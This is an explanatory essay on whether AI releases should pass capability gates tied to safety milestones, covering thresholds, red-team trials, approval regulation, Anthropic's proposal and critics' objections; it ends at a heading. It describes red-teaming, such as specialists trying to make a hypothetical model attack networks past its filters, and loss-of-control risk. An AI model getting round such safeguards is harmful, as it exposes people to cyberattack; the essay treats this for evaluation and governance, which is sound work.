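# Should AI deployment follow capability gates tied to demonstrated safety milestones?

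## What a capability gate is

A capability gate is a rule that bars an AI developer, the company that trains a model, from releasing a more capable system or widening access to it until the developer has produced specified evidence that the system is safe enough. Proposals for gates mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A single frontier model can write software, answer biology questions and operate a web browser, and it may be harmless in one of these tasks and dangerous in another. Few companies build frontier models because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by international experts.

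An early form of the capability gate is the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines it roughly as a commitment that if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will if necessary delay release or further development until they are in place. The commitment to delay turns a safety policy into a gate. The formula does not specify who decides whether a model has reached X and whether Y is good enough.

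### The four parts

A complete gate has four parts. A capability threshold sets the level of ability at which the gate applies. A safety milestone is the evidence required to pass it. A judge decides whether the evidence meets the milestone. A rule written in advance states what happens if it does not: more safeguards and a second test, narrower access, no release, or withdrawal of a model already in use.

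In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model called Tern and worries that criminals could use it to break into computer networks. The threshold is one break-in per ten attempts on a realistic test network, without human help. A model that exceeds it may not go on general sale as it stands. Tern succeeds in three of ten attempts, so the gate applies. The milestone is a trial of Tern's safeguards in which twenty outside specialists each get two weeks to make it attack a system it should refuse to attack, with its filters and account checks switched on. At most one specialist may succeed. The judge is a testing institute whose fee does not depend on the result. Four specialists succeed, so Tern fails the trial. Under the developer's rule for that outcome, only the forty security firms already using Tern keep access, the developer repairs the filters, and twenty new specialists repeat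 the trial.

Real gates can be much looser than this one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that for some developers, crossing a threshold means "do not release" or "stop development", while for others, each successive threshold calls for particular safeguards. Developers also often leave out a safety margin, an allowance for tests that understate what a model can do and for safeguards that fail. If the real danger point is one break-in out of ten, Tern's gate should apply below it. The milestone may be a single test result, as with Tern, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

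Much of the argument over gates is about who should judge whether a system is safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in civil aviation the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own decision about how much risk to accept.

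When a regulator decides whether a firm has passed a capability gate, political scientists call it approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define this as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before it goes further, for instance by selling a product, and then uses the results to decide whether it may. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it was not approval regulation because no approval depended on those results. A regulator usually demands more proof than a firm would demand of itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from this testing and little from the regulator's decision. A regulator can also require approval before a product is finished. *Certified Safe* (2024),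 a proposal for AI that borrows from aircraft certification, would have a regulator authorise the training of the largest models before it began.

### The steps of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Five levels are enough for gates.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
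| Laboratory testing | Evaluators, in a closed environment | Nearly everything |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff, including for AI research | Access, but not the work the model has already done |
| Selected partners | A small vetted group, over the developer's servers | Access, partner by partner |
| General access | Anyone with an account | Access, but not the outputs users have kept |
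| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing |

At each stage of release up to general access, the model normally runs on machines that the developer controls or rents, and users only send it requests. The developer can therefore change the model, restrict it or switch it off for everybody at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends gradual release partly because starting with a small group gives problems time to surface while the harm they can do is still limited.

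With open weights, unlike hosted models, the decision at a capability gate has to be right the first time. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. After the weights are published, hosting websites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded or make people install a corrected version. Safeguards are also much easier to remove from a downloaded model than from a hosted one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, since the risks cross borders and cannot be undone.

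The earlier steps are somewhat less reversible than they look. A rival can copy part of a hosted model's ability without seeing its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Thieves could take the weights at any point after training, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case up to December 2025. And if a model in internal use has helped to design its successor, switching it off does not undo the design. Internal use is also the step that outsiders see least. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues found that far less is known about how they decide to do this than about how they decide on public release.

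### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can err in two directions. A false approval lets through a system that is not safe enough, and a false refusal holds back one that is. If the institute wrongly passes Tern, a hospital may lose its records to an attacker who got round the filters. If it wrongly fails Tern, another hospital may lose its records through a flaw that its own staff would have found with Tern's help. (Statisticians speak of type I and type II errors, but the numbering is a trap. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, use it the opposite way round from Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*.)

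Viscusi and Zeckhauser put the trade-off in a formula. Suppose a drug's benefits raise a patient's chance of survival by *i* and its side effects lower it by *r*. Someone who counts all deaths alike should take the drug whenever *i* > *r*. Someone who minds a death from the drug more than a death from the disease multiplies *r* by a weight *w*, greater than 1, and takes the drug only if *i* > *w* × *r*. With *w* at 1.5, a drug that saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10 breaks even, although it leaves five more people alive. A regulator using any higher weight would refuse it.

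They think the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, leans this way partly because its officials fear blame. About three decades before the article, they ran a training course for FDA officials and asked them why they did not want to base decisions on their best estimate of a risk when the evidence was uncertain. The most common answer was that nobody wanted to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. People harmed by an approved drug can point to the decision that harmed them, while a patient who dies because a drug was refused appears to have died of the disease.

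The same tendency appears outside regulatory agencies. In a survey that Viscusi and Zeckhauser report, 91 US state judges chose which of two drugs a company should sell for use in medical scans. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists' estimates ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug had the lower expected risk, 57 percent of the judges picked the old one, mostly because they thought a death from a drug with uncertain risk would bring more legal liability.

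Regulators also come under pressure for delay, at least when the people waiting are organised. On 11 October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 empirical studies of FDA approvals, one of which found that media coverage and wealthy patient groups shorten reviews. Most of the 15 measured how fast decisions were, not whether they were right, so they show that pressure can hurry a regulator but not that it produces more false approvals. We can only guess whether an AI regulator would lean towards delay or approval. The pressure against delay would come largely from developers and their customers, who are well funded but less sympathetic than dying patients.

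An uncertain option is more worth trying when the choice can be reversed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser compare two treatments over two periods. One is known to work half the time, and the other works half the time on average, but its true rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent. A patient who starts on the uncertain treatment, keeps it if it works and switches if it fails can expect about 8 percent more healthy time than one who starts on the known treatment, because the patient learns from the first period. The gain depends on being able to switch. For AI, this supports trying a hosted model early with a limited group, provided that one bad period would not be a catastrophe. It does not support releasing weights early, because that cannot be undone.

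### Capability tests and safety tests

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in how it behaves. A model may be able to explain how to develop a bioweapon and still refuse to. Capability tests measure what a model can do, which shows whether it has crossed a threshold. Safety tests provide the evidence for a milestone by measuring what the model will do in use and whether the safeguards around it hold under attack. Tern's three break-ins out of ten were a capability result, while the four specialists who got past its filters produced a safety result.

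*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be far from able to help a novice build a weapon. A capability test can therefore be grounds for exempting a model from a gate, if the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability, but not for letting a model above the threshold through it.

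Safety tests have had less attention. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a programming model's capabilities with those of human experts and rival models, but its only assessment of propensity is an initial one, on honesty. Many other safety tests describe a scene to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers reveal much about an agent, a model with tools that let it act by itself. In a real office, an agent would find the details of the same scene scattered across emails, chat messages and files, with nobody spelling out the choice. They concede that the evidence for their doubt is still preliminary.

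### Older gates and the four positions

Proposals for AI gates draw on three older systems. One is drug trials, in which each phase serves as a gate. Phase I tests basic toxicity, usually in healthy people, and phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. In the United States, the company then submits the results to the FDA, which can refuse to let it sell the drug.

Technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that grew out of work at NASA, are gates based on engineering maturity. They run from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. A device at a high level works in its intended setting, but it may still be unsafe for people nearby.

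Staged permits for self-driving cars gate the public's exposure to them. California, for instance, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public.

There are four positions in the dispute over AI gates, some of them compatible. Supporters of legal gates want a law that forbids release until the developer has shown the required evidence. Opponents expect requiring approval before release to do more harm than good. Others want developers to run the gates themselves, with outsiders checking the tests and the decisions. Still others want a gate before internal use, because they believe a powerful model can do damage inside the company that built it before it is released to the public.

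## The case for gates set by law

Supporters of legal gates point out that a developer knows far more about a new model than anyone outside the company. The developer has the training data, the test results and the staff who built the model, while a government can't stop a dangerous release until it learns of the danger. *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute of how the FDA's methods might apply to AI, gives ChatGPT as an example. Governments were unprepared for ChatGPT's release, and schools and universities had to work out afterwards what to do about machine-written homework.

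A legal gate moves the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it. Without a gate, somebody outside the company has to show that the product causes harm. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the institute's researchers that having to make the case for safety gives companies a reason to educate the agency about their technology.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator made companies do the research before they could enter the market. A gate for AI might likewise bring about tests that nobody would otherwise pay for. This is probably the best reply to the complaint that AI tests are too immature to base a law on, but it assumes that money and effort can produce good tests, as they did for drugs through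 clinical trials.

A regulator has the most power over a company just before a product goes on sale. The FDA can still seek recalls afterwards, but the AI Now Institute found that it is then significantly less able to act and less often successful. Fines are a poor substitute for that power, since a very large technology company can budget for them.

### Rivals, recalls and the number of models

A developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI had pushed its safety team to speed up testing to meet a launch date. The company gets the reward for being first, but much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who never bought anything from it, so even a careful company may take more risk than the public would choose. A law that binds all rivals removes the penalty for waiting, at least among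 those it can reach.

Some harms also cannot be undone. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous, and it contained a chemical used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained, but by then more than 100 people had died. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale. Nobody could recall a model's published weights the way the inspectors recovered those bottles.

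The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes from cases like this that a gate works best when people can already identify a risk but it has not yet spread beyond control. For general-purpose models, the Institute places that point just before wide release. *Certified Safe* adds an earlier gate, before training, to guard against theft.

Supporters add that the law would burden few companies. *Certified Safe* proposes covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). No model had passed that threshold when the paper appeared in 2024. With so few applications, a regulator could study each one closely, and the law would barely affect universities and small companies.

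The AI Now Institute saw this as more like a defect. It objected that a threshold excluding every system in use does not account for how much the risk depends on where people use a system. Compute thresholds also become less useful over time, as *Certified Safe* concedes. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By late 2023 Mistral-7B, with a fortieth as many, outperformed it. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous models. Lowering the threshold would bring in more companies, so even if the burden is narrow at the start, supporters cannot promise that it will stay narrow.

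### Where the gates would stand

*Certified Safe* has the most detailed plan. It imagines a Federal AI Administration that would supervise a model from its first design to its last day in use, with four gates on the way to release:

1. Compute report. The developer states how much computing power it plans to use. Only projects above the threshold, plus a few unusual ones, go on to the next step.
2. Training authorisation. The developer submits the model's design, its safety and security measures, and a forecast of what the model will be able to do at set points during training. Training may not start until the regulator has checked all this.
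3. Certification basis. While the model trains, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans tests for each of them. Both documents then go to the regulator with the finished model.
4. Deployment card. The developer runs the tests and the regulator repeats a sample of them. A board of officials and independent experts then decides. The card states the conditions of release, and any other release is illegal.

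After release the regulator would inspect the developer, collect reports of incidents, and could suspend or revoke the certificate.

The forecast in the second step gives a developer a reason to predict honestly and to get better at forecasting, because errors in either direction cost money. A developer that predicts too much ability has to pay for safeguards it does not need, and one that predicts too little may have its training run halted when the model does better than expected.

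The third step is much less complete. The plan is modeled on aviation, where requirements can be very exact. Emergency lights, for instance, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. *Certified Safe* says that AI requirements should be just as testable and should together cover every serious risk, but it does not list them, so the plan has a sequence of gates without milestones.

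It also relies on aviation's safety record. When it was published, there had been two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people in a type of aircraft the US regulator had certified.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with light requirements, since the safety milestones are still missing. At first a developer would pass the gate by disclosing information and submitting exploratory evidence, including outside audits and perhaps a trial release to a small group such as vetted researchers. The regulator would set firmer standards as it learned. High-risk uses, such as medicine, would face further gates. Compulsory fees from developers would fund much of the work, just as company fees cover about half of the FDA's budget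 of around $8 billion. The AI Now Institute considers the FDA's fees a weakness, because the agency must regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay them.

The two institutes disagree more deeply about what the gate should apply to. AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits a finished product with a stated use, because a reviewer can then check both whether the product works and whether it is safe. It doubts that anyone could list the possible harms of the underlying general-purpose model in advance, and would ask at a minimum for clear documentation of that model.

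Whether a gate should apply to a model or to its individual uses depends on the harm. If a hiring program treats some applicants unfairly, reviewers will find the problem most easily by examining the program as employers use it. But a criminal who wants help breaking into a bank will not submit that use for approval, so here the gate has to apply to the model itself.

### Anthropic's proposal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for legal gates in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The gates would bind his own company, which makes the Claude models. He writes that he had not asked for them earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have required the wrong things. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When a company fixes a rigid list of requirements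 for future models, he says, those that matter very little can take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required only disclosure, such as California's SB 53.

Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, in his view, put the danger beyond doubt. He now thinks that frontier models should go through testing and auditing as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. The new evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. He still only forecasts that the dangers of biological weapons and loss of control "may soon follow" or "may not be far behind", so his earlier worry about premature rules still applies to those risks.

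Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, details the rules. They would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In its earlier endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

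Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Each developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish its own view. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A government agency might eventually do the evaluating itself.

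The framework is less definite about the power to block, offering only "possible approaches". An agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

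Anthropic also suggests limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with a faster route for imminent dangers. It might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own estimate of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal. Anthropic had its own reasons to worry about arbitrary treatment, since, according to Quartz, the government had moved to put it on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

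With all these limits, the framework is weaker than the essay's comparison with aircraft suggests. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell a new type. Under the framework, a developer would publish its test results when it released a model, and the evaluator would review a risk report that might come out only every six months. The framework does not require approval before release, so it is not approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The first dangerous model could therefore be on sale before anyone with the power to stop it had read the evidence. If lawmakers chose the court route, the agency would also have to prove a violation, which would return much of the burden of proof to the government.

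| Proposal | What triggers it | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Wide release of a highly capable general-purpose model | A regulator, with outside audits | No release, or later suspension |
| AI Now Institute | Left open; review fits products with a stated use best | A new or existing agency | Refusal of market entry |
| *Certified Safe* | Plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations | A regulator's review board | No training, a halt to training, no release, or revocation |
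| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | An outside evaluator, then an agency or court | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on models in use |

It was still stricter than what its main rival had proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a release. American states had not gone as far either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did had become law.

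Anthropic has a commercial interest in the plan. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The revenue and spending thresholds would spare start-ups, but large companies would find it easiest to pay for compliance, so critics could call the plan regulatory capture.

### Stricter for models, faster for drugs

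In the same essay, Amodei asks regulators to approve medicines faster. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that many candidates do not work or are unsafe. Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidates, and better ones, and fears that they will overload the approval process. He wants agencies to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, dose-finding studies and control groups, once these methods work.

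He says he treats the two differently because AI quickly brings new dangers that nobody has experience handling. With drugs, he worries more that an old system will hold back the benefits. Parts of this argument are weak. If AI speeds up the making of AI, a regulator of models could face the same flood of applications. The claim that AI will make drugs safer is a prediction by people who build AI, and by the burden-of-proof argument, drug companies should have to demonstrate it in trials.

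A better reason, which Amodei does not give, is that a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill people who never used it. A drug mainly harms the people who take it. It is first tested on a limited number of volunteers, and a regulator can order it off the shelves. This difference would justify a stricter gate for the four risks on his list, but not for everything else a model does. It is also consistent to think that eight years is too long for a drug and that a frontier model should need some approval.

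## The case against approval before release

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration was studying an order under which advanced models would have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened the message, but writers at several American think tanks explained why they thought it was a bad idea. They do not assume that AI is harmless, and Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls the worries about hacking legitimate. The critics expect that delay would lead to deaths and that foreign developers would continue anyway. They also object to how a regulator would use the power to refuse approval.

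### What "safe" would mean

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a drug is a fixed substance with limited, measurable dangers, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and on whatever its users type, so nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. His example is hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods with confidence. The problem persists even though developers have full access to their own models and have worked hard to fix it. Lyons doubts that a government office could do better, and thinks its certificate would give people a false sense of security. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in reply to Hassett, adds that a general-purpose model has endless harmless uses, and a gate would delay all of them because of a few dangerous ones.

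Critics also have a 2026 case to point to, in which government export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable model for some weeks. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the benchmarks for deciding which models fall under the government's voluntary review did not exist yet and might end up classified.

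Supporters can reply that a gate covers much less than a model's overall safety. The trial of Tern's safeguards, for instance, tested only whether specialists could make Tern attack a system, so it did not matter whether Tern also invented court cases. Lawmakers can limit a gate to a few catastrophic harms and leave the rest to other rules, but the gate would then let through any danger not on the list. They can also publish the standard, which would address Londoño's complaint.

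Lyons's argument also counts against his own alternative. He would rely on companies to police themselves because they know their models best, but that knowledge is a weak basis for self-policing if they can't predict how the models will fail.

### Permission to speak

Castro thinks a model is more like software, publishing and speech than a pill. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring government permission to publish. The law mostly deals with harmful speech after publication, through rules on defamation, fraud and incitement. The government does review books by former national security officials in advance, but even that narrow scheme has led to years of disputes over delays.

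Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases the legal case on two doctrines. The first is the right to receive information. The Supreme Court has upheld this right regardless of where the ideas come from, so it should not matter that no human wrote a model's answer. The second is editorial control, which the Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media companies. Barthold applies it to a developer's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails.

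Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a licensing law to survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights or the model itself as a speaker. A ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Requiring a licence to release a model would be an administrative prior restraint, which is easier to defend if the standards are clear, decisions come quickly, a court can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. That last requirement would move the burden of proof from the developer back to the government.

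There is little case law on this. In the 1990s, an academic named Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an arms-export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be speech. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeal judges did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that machines run and people do not read. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so it settles little. Weights look more like object code than like an academic paper, which would help a regulator, but this is uncertain. Neither side of this argument is neutral, since Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours strict limits on AI.

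Mark and Scher consider administrative law a bigger obstacle. Congress would have to pass a statute to give an agency this power, and the agency might then write rules too slowly to keep up. In a podcast for Lawfare, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also discussed the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to require vetting.

A rule that covers only hacking or weapons would be easier to defend than one that covers opinions. The Cato Institute similarly suggests, in its comments on one AI bill, that requirements should be neutral about content and suppress nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms.

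### Favours and punishments

An official who can delay a product can also ask for something in return for approving it. Castro points to Anthropic's dispute with the US military over how the military could use the company's models. If the government had also been able to delay every commercial release, Anthropic would have found it much harder to say no. Castro expects developers under such a system to put more effort into their standing with regulators and less into their technology.

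Critics cite China as a warning of how far approval requirements can go. According to the James Madison Institute, China's algorithm registry started as a light requirement that applied after release. It turned into a licensing system as regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values".

Londoño calls the American arrangement of 2026 "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it was in some ways worse than a formal licence. The tests were officially voluntary, but a company that refused them could expect retaliation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back.

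Londoño's comparison is also the best reply to the favouritism argument. He dislikes FDA-style approval and considers it far too burdensome for AI, but he grants that an agency working under a statute has to give public reasons tied to specific risks, hear appeals and answer to Congress. He also wants Congress to pass a law that limits what officials may do. The government had no approval law in 2026, but it used export controls as leverage. The danger of favouritism is therefore a better reason to write the rules down than to have none, although a written rule will not stop an administration that is willing to bend it.

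### Who can afford the gate

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second, stricter plan, with compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or release. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council and formerly the White House's AI czar, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Businesses that adapt many small models for their own purposes would have to pay for tests repeatedly, while a company with a single family of models would pay for one set.

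If a full set of tests and paperwork costs $30 million, a developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion would spend a thousandth of that revenue, while a start-up that has raised $60 million would spend half its funding. Lyons adds that licences push the remaining firms towards similar products, since all must meet the same requirements. He was unsurprised when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, though he does not doubt that Altman's worries are sincere.

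A law can exempt small companies, as Anthropic's June framework does with its revenue and spending thresholds. That would deal with most of Sacks's long tail of custom models, but a broader exemption would also weaken the gate's protection, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those anybody can download and alter. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, concludes from the capture charge instead that the government should regulate AI without leaving Anthropic and OpenAI to work out how. A company's motive for wanting a rule is a reason to check who drafted the details, but it isn't evidence about whether the rule would prevent harm.

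### Who gets in early

Some organizations can usually use a model before it is approved for general release. OpenAI at first opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who they were, according to a company statement that the Center for American Progress quotes. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release but gave access to partners including Amazon and Google. A small security firm that competes with one of these partners, or a university group that wants to study the model, may have to go without it and get no protection in return.

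Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in remarks reproduced by Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not address those risks, she argues, and would make the public and independent experts wait longer for access.

The usual defence is that a head start lets defenders repair flaws before attackers can find them with the same tool. Most critics accept this. Lyons praises Anthropic's handling of Mythos, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says early access for defenders is reasonable. They disagree with supporters of gates mainly over whether the government should be able to require it. Either way, outside researchers should get early access as well as large customers, and the head start needs an end date. Toner's point is harder to answer, because a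 gate that applies only at release does not restrict internal use.

### What the critics would do instead

Castro would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and have it work with developers who volunteer their models. He would also spend heavily on repairing insecure software, since criminals were exploiting it long before AI made that easier. Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier have proposed a voluntary scheme to "kick the tires" of new models through CAISI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also proposes technical standards, information sharing, and a rapid response when a concrete threat appears.

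Voluntary schemes depend on companies agreeing to take part. Lyons can point out that Anthropic held back Mythos though no law required it to, but that is one case, and another developer may be in more of a hurry to release. The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice once government buyers, courts and business partners expect them.

The critics would rely on the courts to deal with harm that happens anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that in September 2026 Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. Lyons likes lawsuits because each case produces information about which designs and uses hurt people, and the results can lead to industry standards. Constantin compares Sacks's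 view with European law, which from 9 December 2026 applies strict liability to software sold on its own, so an injured person does not have to prove the maker was careless. But the EU's AI Act still requires an assessment of high-risk systems before anyone puts them to use.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company that helps cause a pandemic can't pay for the damage, so it may take less care than the damage would justify. Suing can also be harder than the critics suggest. Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislatures that existing law is enough, then telling courts that it was never designed for AI. Lawsuits seem better suited to harms that are common, limited and easy to trace.

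### Where the drug model fits badly

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell take a position between the two camps. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has spent much of his career studying the FDA. He and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for drugs and ask how many of them hold for frontier AI. They do not say whether approval is the best system even for drugs.

A drug regulator knows what it is regulating because a molecule stays the same from trial to pharmacy, but an AI model can change after release. Customers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, or connect it to software that lets it use tools, and either change can alter its risks. It is unclear how much change makes a new product that needs its own approval. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft by Carpenter alone, argues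 that a broad definition covers so many models that inspectors spread themselves thin and miss dangerous ones, while a narrow one lets dangerous models escape review. Frequent changes also make it harder to gather statistical evidence. Researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but they may learn little about the next version of a model from an incident with an earlier one.

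AI models also differ from drugs in that an unreleased model is worth stealing, while few people would want to steal a failed drug. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval might have to come before a large training run, or even before a company operates the data centre.

A regulator also needs to know which firms to supervise. The main developers are easy to identify, but many more companies build products on their models, often without the money or inside knowledge to test them properly. Doctors and the courts exercise some control over how people use approved drugs, but no equivalent profession oversees how the public uses AI.

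The most serious mismatch between drugs and AI is in how well regulators know the possible harms. Drug regulators know from long experience to look for liver damage, and they can estimate how often it happens. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell think that with AI, even the list may be incomplete. They also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

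Carpenter's draft explains the difficulty with a basic rule of probability. If harms *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on can't happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their separate chances:

*P*(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or …) = *P*(*A*₁) + *P*(*A*₂) + …

If a drug injures the liver in 2 of every 100 patients and the heart in 1 other, 3 in 100 suffer one of these injuries. A regulator can weigh that figure against the drug's benefits. Regulators can't calculate such a total without a list of harms, and Carpenter notes that medicine took a century or more to develop its list.

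Developers partly get around this with red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests regulators use to see whether banks would survive a crisis. Both depend on somebody imagining the right scenario, and the stress tests done before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The opposite danger is that a tester who can imagine the end of the world will use it to justify the strictest possible rule. Carpenter and Ezell say a regulator would have to consider how people would respond to a disaster as well as how bad it could get.

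A well-designed test is useless if nobody checks that the company ran it. After the FDA approved a set of new drugs in 2008, companies had to complete 85 further studies, but five years later they had completed only 26. American banks, by contrast, have more than 60,000 government examiners. AI developers face far less scrutiny, and many are reluctant to share details of their models.

Carpenter and Ezell also describe the risks from AI as potentially "diffusive and contagious". A model trained under loose rules in one country could do damage in many others. Some biological medicines can spread infections too, but specialists know at least some of the warning signs. Matching rules across borders would therefore matter much more for AI than for drugs. A developer might also train a model in secret, although the largest training runs use so much money, electricity and computing power that the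 companies supplying the computers could notice.

Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest of these obstacles are enforcing the tests and restrictions and, probably more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Since they wrote in 2024, indicators have improved somewhat for hacking, because testers can count break-ins, but much less for loss of control, where it is harder to say what to count.

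### When approval could work

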